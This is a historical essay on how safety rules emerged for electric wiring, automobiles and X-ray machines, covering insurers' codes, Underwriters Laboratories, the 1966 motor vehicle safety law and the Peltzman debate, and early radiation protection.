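In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in November 1889, Edison cited a record of nearly one hundred deaths and sorted lighting currents into four classes. He wrote that the low-voltage continuous current his company sold was harmless and that the alternating current his competitors sold meant "instantaneous death". He opposed burying the wires because, he argued, no known insulation would hold a high-voltage current for long, and the current would leak into telephone lines and then into houses. He wanted a legal limit of 600 or 700 volts on continuous current and,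 if possible, a complete ban on alternating current. The president of the city's Board of Health had already come to favor controlling the current by ordinance, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*.

Part of his case was sound. High voltage made the wires deadly, and companies used it mainly to save money on copper and on land for generating stations. He calculated that splitting a circuit of forty arc lamps into four would cut the voltage to 500 but take two and a half times as much copper. His argument for banning alternating current was much weaker. He classed continuous current at 2,000 volts as dangerous to life too, so the ban would have left deadly arc circuits in place while removing his main competitors from the market. New York buried its wires over the next few years, and alternating current became the basis of the modern grid.

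### Merrill and the testing laboratory

Rules for installing wires were of limited use if the switches and sockets were bad. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, suggested that his employer test electrical equipment before it went on sale. The employer turned him down, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories.

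The Chicago world's fair of 1893 gave Merrill another chance. Its buildings had miles of new wiring close to walls of plaster and jute, a coarse plant fibre that burns easily. In 1892 the insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, which led the fair's director to strengthen the fire brigade and the water supply and to accept stricter inspections than he had planned. Chicago's insurers then brought in Merrill to examine the wiring, and they insured the fair at least partly because of his work.

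Manufacturers he had met at the fair asked him how to show that their products were safe. With money from two regional insurers' organisations and $350 worth of equipment, he opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. The laboratory later became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. His first report, signed on 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos paper sold as fireproof insulation. He found that it resisted fire but absorbed moisture and did not insulate. In 1895 he and his small staff carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

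### One national code

By 1896 the United States had five competing sets of wiring rules. Insurers and electrical companies had agreed on a joint draft in 1890 and 1891, but the bureau they set up to maintain it never met again. William Brophy, speaking for the lighting companies at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896, complained that insurers had since changed the rules without them. The president of the lighting companies' association added that frequent changes forced his members to throw out large stocks of material.

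The conference, held in New York, brought together insurers, engineers, architects, fire officials and the main electrical companies. They spent much of the first afternoon discussing how much current a wire could safely carry. For a copper wire nearly half an inch thick, two of the codes allowed 175 amperes and a third allowed 218. Arthur Kennelly, the engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower figure, explained that it let the wire warm by only 18°F. A person could keep hold of a wire at up to 122°F, so a rise of 36°F would still be safe on an 86°F summer day. He thought the British limit of a 30°F rise was good because it left a margin of about 20 per cent in current for overloads. The delegate from the manufacturer General Electric wanted to allow a 54°F rise, which would have needed less copper.

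Alfred Stone, an architect, asked whether the extra heat might damage the insulation. Kennelly knew of no such danger. The final code nevertheless allowed only 210 amperes for rubber-covered wire of that size, compared with 312 for wire with a weatherproof coating. According to a note, the limit for rubber was lower because heat gradually ruined it.

A committee of seven, three of them from insurers' organisations, merged the five codes and drew on British and German rules. Earley reports that the draft went to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. Under the code, installers were to treat every conductor as bare, however well insulated, and had to fit a fuse or circuit breaker near where supply wires entered a building.

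The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* often required an "approved" fitting without describing one, which left much to the inspector's judgment. The 1899 edition therefore came with a list of approved fittings and advised against using any others. Although such a list was voluntary, manufacturers whose products were not on it could be shut out of much of the market.

### From fittings to household appliances

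The rules covered appliances later than wiring, and at first covered only their connection to the wiring. The 1897 code required a switch and a fuse or circuit breaker for each electric heater, a nameplate with the heater's maker and capacity, and approved insulation on the cords of portable devices such as irons, but it did not prescribe how to build the iron itself.

The first standards for appliances themselves came from UL's product testing, and their dates are less certain. *Some History of Residential Wiring Practices in the U.S.* (Dini, 2006) gives 1905 for the electric iron, 1909 for the vacuum cleaner and 1911 for the toaster, but its list mixes the year UL first listed a product with the year the product became available. The 1897 code already mentions irons, so 1905 is probably the year UL first listed one. By the early 1920s UL had a separate code of standards for building and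 testing electrical appliances.

UL began putting labels on approved products in 1905 or 1906. Merrill thought that one tested sample was weak evidence about the thousands of copies that followed, so his inspectors went to the factories and checked the output against the sample. In a 1914 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), Merrill reported inspections at about 1,000 factories and 40 million labels in the previous year. Manufacturers paid for the tests whether or not their products passed, and in about 1916 roughly half did.

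### How the rules became law

Cities turned the insurers' rules into binding standards by adopting them. Pittsburgh, an early adopter, began printing a manual in September 1895 that combined the underwriters' rules with the state laws and city ordinances under which its electrical bureau carried out inspections. Morris Mead, who represented the bureau at the 1896 conference, told the other delegates not to put their rules "on a basis of 'Please, will you.'" Massachusetts already required each of its cities to appoint an inspector of wires. Brophy, who had inspected wiring in Boston, said that his trouble came from cheap operators, not established contractors. The cheap operators did bad work without telling the insurer or the city, and insurance alone could not easily reach them.

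Britain gave a national body the power to make binding rules much earlier. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, issue safety regulations with the force of law for companies that supplied electricity. Edison praised the arrangement and complained that in New York nobody seemed to know who had authority to act.

American federal law on the products came in 1972, when Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act. The act created a commission with power to set binding standards for household goods and to ban dangerous ones. This was about 90 years after the New York insurers' rules and nearly 70 after UL's probable first listing of an iron. Cities still sometimes make UL's standards compulsory. Brady reports in *129 Years* that New York's council did so in 2023 for powered mobility devices such as electric bicycles.

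### Fire first, shock much later

If insurers' losses shaped the rules, protection against fire should have come well before protection against shock. The dates in Dini's history mostly fit that prediction:

| Year | Requirement in American rules | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | Insulation, spacing and a shut-off (New York) | Fire |
| 1897 | Fuses or circuit breakers where wires enter a building | Fire |
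| 1947 | Grounded outlets in laundries | Shock |
| 1962 | Grounding in all new household circuits | Shock |
| 1968 | Ground-fault interrupters for underwater pool lights | Shock |
| 1975 | Ground-fault interrupters for bathroom outlets | Shock |

A grounded outlet has a third contact that connects an appliance's metal case to the earth. If a loose wire touches the case, the current has an easy path away and the fuse blows. A ground-fault interrupter compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back, and cuts the power if some is escaping, perhaps through a person.

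Insurers also resisted one kind of grounding. In the early 1890s the New York underwriters condemned connecting one wire of the supply circuit to the earth, because they thought it could cause fires. Grounding the circuit this way limits the voltage that can reach a house if a high-voltage line falls across the supply. The Edison utilities favoured it, though critics said they only wanted to save copper. The code recommended this grounding in 1903 and required it in 1913.

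British engineers, who had no fire claims to pay, included limits to protect people from shock in the first edition of their rules, only eight months after New York's insurers had left shock out of theirs. But insurers' incentives cannot explain the whole delay. The ground-fault interrupter did not exist until the 1960s. Many people also shared Edison's belief that household voltages were harmless, and even the British engineers accepted up to 200 volts in a room. The American code also addressed shock to some extent. In 1897 it recommended insulated platforms around certain high-voltage machines, so that a worker would have to stand on one to touch the machine.

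Asbestos is a starker example of the same blind spot. UL acknowledges in its history that its early work and that of the fire insurers helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material reduced fire losses, but people who breathed its dust fell ill decades later, and fire insurers did not have to pay for those illnesses.

### Results and criticism

It is hard to show that the rules reduced fires. A good test would compare fires per wired building before and after a city adopted the rules, but the usual evidence is much weaker. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the Chicago fair ran without a major electrical fire, whereas Earley writes that the jute on its Palace of Electricity frequently caught fire. In 1903, six years after the national code appeared, a short circuit in a stage light started a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theater that killed 602 people. A UL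 vice-president put the country's fire losses in 1921 at close to $500 million, but that figure covers fires of every kind in a growing country, so it is weak evidence about wiring.

The evidence on electric shock is better. Accidental electrocutions in the United States exceeded 1,100 a year by 1970. Dini reports that the number had halved 25 years after the ground-fault interrupter was introduced, although electricity use had more than doubled. Other changes, including grounded outlets, must have contributed.

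Critics suspected from the start that the rule writers would serve their own profit. At the 1896 conference, Stone pointed out that Westinghouse had a seat while another manufacturer, Western Electric, did not, and he questioned whether manufacturers belonged there at all. The delegates proposed that manufacturers could attend future meetings but not vote on the rules. This limited the manufacturers' influence but did not end it, since General Electric's delegate had helped write the proposal and had moved the resolution that created the drafting committee.

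UL had a conflict of interest because it depended on insurers for support and on manufacturers for fees. Disputes over its decisions led to lawsuits, and an official of the National Board of Fire Underwriters worried that the insurers would be drawn into them. UL separated from the board financially in 1917, partly to answer outsiders who thought it served the insurers. It then relied more on the companies whose products it judged. UL charged for tests whether or not the product passed, which reduced the temptation to approve bad products, but a manufacturer that expected to fail could still choose not to submit its product.

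Insurers wanted fewer fires, manufacturers wanted to use less copper, and lighting companies wanted rules that stayed the same from year to year. The compromise on wire capacity seems intended to satisfy all three groups. None of this proves that insurers or large manufacturers rigged the code.

### The five dates for wiring and appliances

| Date | Wiring | Household appliances |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | About 1880 | By 1897 |
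| First known harm | 1881: fires in New England mills | No agreed first case |
| First written standard | 1881: New York insurers' rules | 1897 for cords and heaters; about 1905 for the product |
| First law | 1884: New York's law on overhead wires (Britain: 1882) | 1972: first general federal law |
| First binding safety requirement | Street wires: November 1885 on paper, enforced from October 1889 | Cords and heaters: after 1897, where cities adopted the code |
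| | Indoor wiring: by 1895 in Pittsburgh | The product: federal power to set standards from 1972 |

The first written standard for wiring came about a year after sales began and less than a year after harm occurred. Binding requirements for street wires took about 5 years on paper and 9 in practice, and those for indoor wiring took roughly 15 years in a city that acted early. Protection against shock took far longer. The code did not require grounding in every new household circuit until 1962, about 80 years after the first sales and 73 years after the deaths in New York.

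## Automobiles: rules for drivers first, rules for car design in 1966

Britain restricted motor vehicles about two decades before anyone could buy a petrol car. These were steam traction engines, some weighing twelve to fourteen tons, which pulled loads along roads built for horses. Parliament passed a first law on them in 1861 and a much stricter one, the Locomotive Act, in July 1865. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), the 1865 Act required a crew of at least three for any self-propelled road vehicle, with one person walking at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in open country and two in towns. Breaking the rules carried a fine of up to ten pounds.

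Members of Parliament worried about collisions and about horses bolting at the sight of an engine. They had heard of fatal accidents, but these were still uncommon, so the Act was mainly meant to prevent future harm. Carriage makers and railway companies, which expected new competition, also lobbied for strict limits.

The rules made some sense for a fourteen-ton engine, but they also applied to the one-ton petrol cars that inventors were building by the 1890s. In 1896 Parliament freed cars from the walking escort and raised the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour. Critics then and since have argued that the earlier rules held Britain back for three decades and deprived it of an early lead over France, Germany and the United States. Opponents of early AI regulation now cite this history as a warning.

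There is little evidence for this. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports the claim without testing it, and the dates support only a weaker version. Karl Benz began selling petrol cars in Germany in the late 1880s, so the Act could have held back British petrol cars by a decade at most. American firms began regular sales only in 1896, the year Britain relaxed its rules, so they had no real head start. French and German makers did use those years to build an industry. Nobody knows whether British engineers would have developed light steam carriages in the 1870s if the law had let the carriages go faster than walking pace. The Act probably delayed British makers by some years, but we can only guess how many.

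### American rules for owners and drivers

In 1896 the Duryea Motor Wagon Company of Springfield, Massachusetts, built thirteen cars for sale. In September 1899 an electric taxi fatally injured Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. Historians usually count him as the first American pedestrian killed by a motor vehicle.

State laws followed quickly. In 1901 New York began registering cars and Connecticut set speed limits, and in 1903 Massachusetts and Missouri began requiring drivers' licences. States also required brakes, lamps and a horn, but generally made the motorist responsible for them, not the manufacturer. All this happened before most people could afford a car. Ford's Model T arrived only in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

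The rules varied so much from state to state that Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, held national conferences on street safety in 1924 and 1926. The second produced a model code on registration, licensing and the rules of the road, according to *Chapter 4* (2024) of the Federal Highway Administration's history of federal road safety policy. States did not have to adopt the code, and forty years later a House committee still complained of a "lamentable lack of success" in persuading them to pass even minimum uniform rules.

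Only voluntary standards covered the car itself. The Society of Automotive Engineers, founded in 1905, began writing them in earnest around 1910, mainly so that bolts, tubing and other parts from different suppliers would fit. This saved manufacturers money. Some of the standards may also have made cars safer, but unlike the insurers' wiring rules, they did not come from people who had to pay for accidents. In 1959 the manufacturers' trade association told Congress that government standards were unnecessary because nationally recognised ones already existed.

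### A large toll, one crash at a time

Traffic killed fewer than 2,000 Americans in 1910, about 12,000 in 1920 and more than 30,000 in 1930. Over the next three decades, annual deaths rose and fell without a clear trend, while deaths per mile driven dropped steeply.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 39,643 | 14.7 |
| 1956 | 39,628 | 6.4 |
| 1964 | 47,700 | 5.6 |
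| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.3 |

According to a federal estimate, cars had killed nearly 1.3 million people in the United States by early 1959 and permanently injured another 3 to 4 million. In 1937, traffic killed about 109 people a day, roughly as many as Elixir Sulfanilamide killed in total that autumn. But the traffic deaths were spread over many separate crashes in thousands of places, among people with no connection to one another, and the local police could usually blame a driver.

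The falling rate per mile also made it easy to believe that existing policy was working. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book did much to change the law, called this an illusion of progress. He preferred deaths per 100,000 people, which had barely moved: 26.1 in 1940, 23.0 in 1950 and 24.9 in 1964. Driving a given distance had become safer, but Americans were about as likely as before to die on the road in a given year. The rate per mile is better for judging whether a trip has become safer, while the rate per head better measures how much harm cars do to a country. Neither shows why a rate changed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former New York state official and later a senator, suspected that much of the improvement came from doctors getting better at keeping crash victims alive.

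### Blaming the driver

The usual explanation for traffic deaths was bad driving. Safety campaigners spoke of "the nut behind the wheel", and most accounts blamed drivers for nine out of ten accidents. The standard remedy was the "three Es" of enforcement, education and engineering. Nader pointed out that enforcement and education were aimed at the motorist and that engineering had come to mean highway engineering, so none of the three addressed the design of the car.

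Car manufacturers paid for much of this message. Four of their executives founded the Automotive Safety Foundation in 1937 to promote better driving and better roads. In 1954 President Eisenhower set up a Committee for Traffic Safety and chose Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, to lead it. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), which summarises Nader's account, the committee had government offices, but the foundation and an insurers' group provided most of the money for its senior staff. William Bethea, the committee's director until 1961, said the members "never want to talk about the vehicle".

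The committee and its allies preferred publicity, promoting a national Safe Driving Day in 1954 and 1955 and then a campaign called "Back the Attack on Traffic Accidents". In June 1957 Curtice told the National Safety Council, the main private safety organisation, that "unrealistic critics" wanted radical changes in car design, perhaps with the government as chief engineer. He said the driver was "the real key to the problem". The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024) also describes a survey that Curtice's own committee distributed in 1958, on what a slogan such as "Drive Safely!" meant to motorists. The researchers concluded that it probably meant nothing, since each driver thought himself better than average and assumed the slogan was for somebody else.

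Police and court practices also encouraged the focus on drivers. Police reports recorded crashes as traffic violations, and courts decided who should pay by asking which driver was at fault, so both produced a great deal of evidence about drivers and very little about car parts such as steering columns. President Eisenhower also had a principled reason not to intervene, because he thought traffic safety was the states' responsibility. The emphasis on roads was partly right, since accident rates on highways with fully controlled access were only a third to a half of those on roads without it.

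In February 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads, then part of the Commerce Department, sent Congress a report that undermined the case for blaming drivers. It called the nine-in-ten figure "of doubtful validity" because a crash results from the driver, the car and the road together, and because the crash often destroys the evidence about the car. Research had not shown that driver education reduced accidents, and the usual licence tests had little relation to safety. A later analysis by the bureau found that the people who had accidents were almost entirely different each year. Removing everyone who had two or more accidents in one year would have left the next year's total almost unchanged.

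### The second collision

A different line of research started from the fact that people often survived crashes that should have killed them. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in 1917, studied people who had lived through long falls. In 1942 he argued that the human body could withstand very large forces if something spread them out and made the stop less sudden. He later led crash-injury research at Cornell University's medical college.

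In 1947 Cornell's aeronautical laboratory in Buffalo began to apply what it knew about aircraft to cars. Its researchers distinguished the car's crash from a second collision a moment later, when the occupants hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the road. Only the second collision injured them, so a car could protect people even when it crashed. The researchers tested padding with hens' eggs, then plastic heads, and finally dummies.

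Their advice amounted to packing a passenger like a fragile parcel, tightly, in a strong case with a fastened lid and no hard objects inside. In 1955, with money from the insurer Liberty Mutual, they began designing a demonstration car with doors that stayed shut in a crash, bars to protect the roof, headrests, and restraints for every occupant. The driver sat in the middle, as far as possible from the sides.

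Nader accused insurers other than Liberty Mutual of knowing for years which designs injured people and keeping the information from their own policyholders. He thought they had little reason to care, because they now earned much more from investing premiums than from the premiums themselves. New York's fire insurers, by contrast, had written wiring rules almost at once. One difference is that a building's owner could replace bad wires to get a policy, whereas a driver could not easily rebuild his car.

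The armed forces had a more direct interest, because at the height of the Korean War the Air Force was losing more men in car accidents than to the enemy. John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, had ridden rocket sleds to find out how sudden a stop a strapped-in person could survive. He invited car safety experts to his base in New Mexico, where his staff demonstrated seat belts. He told the experts that belts would save a large percentage of the servicemen dying on the roads.

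Doctors outside the armed forces reached similar conclusions. C. Hunter Shelden wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that almost nothing inside a car provided for safety. In April 1959 Moynihan brought the medical argument to general readers in a magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". He explained that public-health doctors were used to changing whatever was easiest to control, and that the designs of a few American car companies, decided by perhaps a dozen people, were much easier to control than the behaviour of 80 million drivers.

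Nobody knew how many lives safer cars would save, and researchers agreed on this much less than on what to change. A Cornell study estimated that seat belts alone would save 5,500 a year, a congressman claimed 10,000 to 20,000, and Shelden thought that removing dangerous features from car interiors would save 28,500.

### Why manufacturers did not act alone

Manufacturers replied that safety did not sell. Their main evidence was that the 1956 Ford, which the company advertised for its safety features, sold less well than the Chevrolet. Nader disputed this reading, pointing out that Chevrolet had outsold Ford in other years too, that the 1956 Ford had barely changed from the year before, and that Ford's own figures showed buyers liked the safety options. The National Safety Council's magazine reported at the time that no optional feature in Ford's history had caught on so fast in its first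 year. Seat belts were less popular, and by 1959 only about 1 per cent of American drivers used them, though dealers discouraged buyers from ordering them and they were expensive and awkward to install.

Charles Bennett, a congressman from Florida, thought the market prevented even willing companies from improving safety voluntarily, because a maker who offered a less powerful or more expensive car would lose customers to rivals. If the law required every company to add the same equipment, none would lose sales to a cheaper, more dangerous competitor. This was a good argument for a binding standard, even if manufacturers cared whether their customers died. It was weaker for very cheap changes. Public-health officials had asked for fittings in every car, at a cost of about fifty cents, so that owners could attach their own seat belts. The manufacturers refused, mainly because of the expense.

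### Congress starts with the government's own cars

Kenneth Roberts, a Democrat from Alabama, began holding House hearings on traffic safety in 1956. He initially assumed the facts would settle the argument once people heard them. By 1958 he had introduced a bill to require safety devices in new cars. After it failed, he turned to a narrower bill that covered only cars bought by the federal government.

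The government bought only about 10,000 vehicles a year, a tiny share of the market, but Roberts expected its safety specifications to spread to other buyers. At hearings in July 1959, the manufacturers opposed every bill under consideration, although they agreed with the bills' aims. The Commerce Department and the government's purchasing agency also thought Roberts's bill was unnecessary because the agency could already order any safety equipment it wanted, but Roberts replied that it had never done so.

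The House passed the purchasing bill in 1959 and 1962, but it died in the Senate both times. It became law on 30 August 1964, after Roberts agreed to support a senator's bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that November. In June 1965 the purchasing agency published standards for 17 items, including seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns, and brakes with a backup. Nader complained that the agency had let company engineers comment on the text until it went to the printer, and that the result mostly endorsed equipment already on sale.

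Meanwhile, the figures that had reassured people were getting worse. Traffic deaths rose by a quarter, from 38,091 in 1961 to 47,700 in 1964, and the death rate per mile also rose. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut warned that 100,000 people a year would die by 1975 if the trend continued. In March 1965 he opened Senate hearings on the federal role in traffic safety.

### Nader and General Motors

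Nader had written about unsafe cars since 1959 and had worked on the subject as a consultant to Moynihan at the Labor Department. Grossman Publishers released his book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, on 30 November 1965. Its first chapter attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a small General Motors car. He argued that the car's rear end could slide out in a turn and cause it to roll over. The rest of the book criticised almost everyone involved in road safety, including manufacturers, insurers, the National Safety Council and the president's committee.

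Nader testified before Ribicoff's subcommittee on 10 February 1966. He said drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should provide "a second line of defense". The next day two men asked a guard at the Capitol where Nader had gone, and the guard called the police. When Ribicoff's chief counsel heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

*A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that private detectives had been questioning Nader's friends and relatives about his politics, his private life and whether he was anti-Semitic. On 9 March General Motors admitted ordering an investigation, which it called routine. On 22 March James Roche, the company's president, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing. He denied that the company had tried to trap Nader with women or had any interest in his personal habits. Nader sued, and his lawyers obtained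 a recording that one of the detectives had secretly made of his instructions. In it, the lawyer who had hired him said General Motors wanted something on Nader "to get him out of their hair, and to shut him up". The company settled in 1970 for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

The book had sold steadily before the scandal and became a bestseller after it. But the scandal was not the only reason Congress passed a law. President Johnson announced in January that he would propose one, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had both called for safer cars by the start of February, and Johnson sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before the company's admission.

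The effect on the law's contents is easier to see. According to Helen Kahn, a reporter for the trade paper *Automotive News*, the manufacturers at first wanted no bill. They then accepted one that would let them and the states set the standards, with the federal government able to step in if it chose. In her account, after the headlines about detectives they asked for mandatory standards but still wanted a large role for the states. Congress strengthened the bill at each stage, and Kahn thought the House did so partly to avoid looking as if it had sold out to the industry. The Senate passed its version 76 to 0 in June, and the House approved the final text 365 to 0. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966, together with a second act on state road safety programmes.

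Rising deaths, rather than any single crash, gave Congress a reason to legislate. A decade of hearings and research provided the content of the Act. The scandal made it politically dangerous to defend the manufacturers, much as the exposure of the patent-medicine trade had in 1906.

### What the Act required

The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to issue the first safety standards for new vehicles by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing, and revised ones a year later. The standards had to protect the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happened. The requirement to protect people during accidents put the idea of the second collision into law. Manufacturers had to tell buyers about safety defects, and they faced a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation, up to a limit of $400,000 for a related series of violations,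 which was a small sum for General Motors.

The first standards took effect in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main equipment that the new federal rules required:

- seat belts for all occupants
- a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash
- a windshield that resists penetration
- a dual braking system, so that one failure does not disable all the brakes
- a padded instrument panel

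All five had counterparts in the 1965 purchasing list, which helps explain how officials could work so fast. Many new cars also already had seat belts, because some states had begun to require them in the early 1960s.

Under the Act, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the standards and can then sell them without the premarket approval that new drugs have needed since 1938.

### Did the standards save lives?

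Annual deaths kept rising after the Act and reached a record 54,589 in 1972. That is little evidence of whether the standards worked, because they applied only to new cars and Americans were driving more each year. Deaths then fell sharply to 45,196 in 1974, but that was during an oil shortage that brought a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. By 2019 about 36,000 people a year were dying, and the death rate per mile was a quarter of what it had been in 1970, according to *Traffic Safety*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards. This decline doesn't prove the standards worked either, because the rate had also more than halved between 1940 and 1962, when there were no federal design standards.

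The economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules and compared it with the actual rate. As he recalled in the Chicago Booth Review (2016), his research assistant could find no benefit. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, so the rules might save people inside cars while killing more pedestrians and others outside them.

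The number of deaths equals the number of crashes multiplied by the average number of deaths per crash. If new equipment cuts deaths per crash by 20 per cent, but bolder driving raises the number of crashes by 25 per cent, the number of deaths stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Most of the later evidence suggests that drivers do not respond that strongly.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman should have separated deaths in crashes involving cars from deaths in those involving motorcycles. When Robertson separated them and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, the same model showed that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no sign of riskier driving. Crandall and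 Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than the protection from the equipment.

Later studies support Peltzman's idea more than his result. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting behaviour, but that these tests used national or state totals, which cannot show whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks. Most likely, some drivers offset part of the safety benefit by taking more risks.

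NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. If that is right, more than twice as many people would have died that year without the safety equipment. The agency estimates the total cost at roughly $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, in 2019 dollars and with a value placed on lost quality of life.

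Manufacturers adopted some of the equipment voluntarily, so not all of the benefit in these figures is due to the standards. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63 per cent of the net benefits to the legal requirements. The estimates also depend largely on comparing how well people fared in crashes with and without each device, which could miss extra crashes caused by bolder driving. Jensen, a journalist for FairWarning, reports that the agency says no database could produce an exact count of lives saved. But even if only 63 per cent of the 860,000 lives saved were due to the rules, and riskier driving offset half of that gain, the standards would still have saved about 270,000 people.

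### The five dates for automobiles

| Date | Event in the United States | Year |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Duryea cars; the Model T follows in 1908 | 1896 |
| First known harm | Henry Bliss, a pedestrian in New York | 1899 |
| First written standard | Connecticut's speed limits (Britain: Locomotive Acts, 1861 and 1865) | 1901 |
| First law | State registration and speed laws | 1901 |
| First binding safety requirement | For drivers: state speed limits | 1901 |
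| | For car design: state seat-belt laws | Early 1960s |
| | For car design nationwide: federal standards under the 1966 Act | 1968 |

Rules for drivers came 5 years after the first sales and 2 years after the first known death, while national rules for the car itself came 72 and 69 years after those events. The wait for design standards was 60 years if counted from the Model T, when ordinary families began to buy cars. De Haven's 1942 paper on surviving falls, part of the research behind the design rules, came only 26 years before the first federal standards.

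## X-ray machines in clinics and shoe shops

Doctors began buying X-ray machines in 1896 to look inside patients, and shoe shops began buying them around 1920 to show customers how their shoes fitted. The radiation was dangerous in both places, but doctors had written safety rules by 1913, while shops had none until 1946. Doctors acted sooner largely because X-rays were injuring them.

### Injuries within months

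The German physicist Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. Anyone could produce them with a suitable glass tube and a high-voltage supply, which many laboratories already owned, so instrument makers could sell complete outfits within months.

The first reports of X-ray injuries appeared in 1896, including a severe case of inflamed skin in July. Operators had no instrument to measure a tube's output, so they put a hand in the beam and judged its strength by how much the skin reddened. This reddening, called erythema, requires a large dose, and some early radiologists eventually lost fingers. Thomas Edison experimented with X-rays in the late 1890s, and his assistant Clarence Dally died of his injuries in 1904. In *Radiation History in the U.S*, Ballard blames the death on how little the two men understood the danger.

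Burns could take days or weeks to appear, which made explanations other than X-rays easier to believe. According to the European Environment Agency, some doctors blamed static electricity or a patient's unusual sensitivity, and some denied that X-rays were harmful at all. But William Rollins, a Boston dentist, recommended shielding the tube and narrowing the beam. He was also the first to suggest a tolerance dose, an amount of radiation that a person could receive regularly without injury.

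His test, published in 1902, counted radiation as safe if it was too weak to fog a photographic plate. In later units, this allowed about 10 roentgens a day, a hundred times the American limit of the 1930s. The limit depended on the plate's sensitivity because nobody yet knew how much radiation the body could tolerate.

### Rules written by the profession

The German radiologists' society published recommendations on protection in 1913, and its British counterpart followed in 1915. Those dates come from *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981), a National Bureau of Standards history by Lauriston Taylor, the physicist who led the bureau's X-ray work from 1927. Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection* dates both sets of guidance to 1915. It says they restricted X-ray work to qualified doctors with experience in it, and required operators to enclose the tube, test the shields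 they bought, and stop using their hands to check the beam. According to Meinhold, one reason for the guidance was concern about "unqualified" practitioners, so it probably also protected the doctors' business.

Early X-ray tubes contained some gas, which made them erratic. Around 1913, William Coolidge of General Electric developed a tube with a heated filament and almost no gas. It ran steadily at a far higher output. At a New York hotel dinner held to introduce the tube, Coolidge turned the machine up as far as it would go, with only an open lead-glass bowl to protect the guests.

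Military doctors used the new X-ray tubes heavily in the First World War. By Taylor's account, hundreds of doctors and technicians suffered severe injuries or died from radiation exposure. When the war ended, the profession feared that it would have to give up X-rays unless it found better protection.

Doctors also had trouble telling whether the protection they bought was any good. Purchase specifications for lead glass required only "adequate" or "sufficient" shielding. When the bureau tested samples during the war, some turned out to be ordinary window glass.

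A British committee on X-ray and radium protection published detailed recommendations in 1921. Meinhold attributes the timing to the Coolidge tube, the growing trade in radium, and battlefield experience. The American Roentgen Ray Society adopted rules closely modelled on the British ones in 1922, after the Philadelphia radiologist George Pfahler had spent six years urging his colleagues to take protection more seriously.

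In 1928 an international congress of radiologists adopted common recommendations on radiation protection and set up a committee to maintain them. In 1929 Taylor, the committee's American member, organised the Advisory Committee on X-Ray and Radium Protection in the United States. The National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) notes that the Advisory Committee has remained non-governmental, although Congress chartered it in 1964.

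The American committee had eight members. Two came from each of the two radiological societies, one from the American Medical Association, and one, Taylor, from the bureau. The equipment manufacturers elected the other two, including Coolidge. The 1896 wiring conference, by contrast, had wanted to deny manufacturers a vote.

The committee's first handbook, the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1931), set out how to build and run an X-ray room. It called for 1.5 millimetres of lead around a machine working at 100,000 volts and 4 millimetres around one at 200,000 volts. It also called for staff to have regular blood counts and four weeks' holiday a year. The committee took its rules on storing X-ray film, which burned easily, from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, publisher of the wiring code. The handbook was a voluntary standard, although a government bureau printed it.

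The rules also reflected who had written them. For diagnostic rooms, the handbook had thirteen numbered paragraphs on protecting doctors and staff, and two on protecting the patient. According to Taylor's history, injuries to patients were very rare and seldom serious, which is a partial defence of this imbalance. A patient had a few exposures, while a radiologist worked beside the machine every day.

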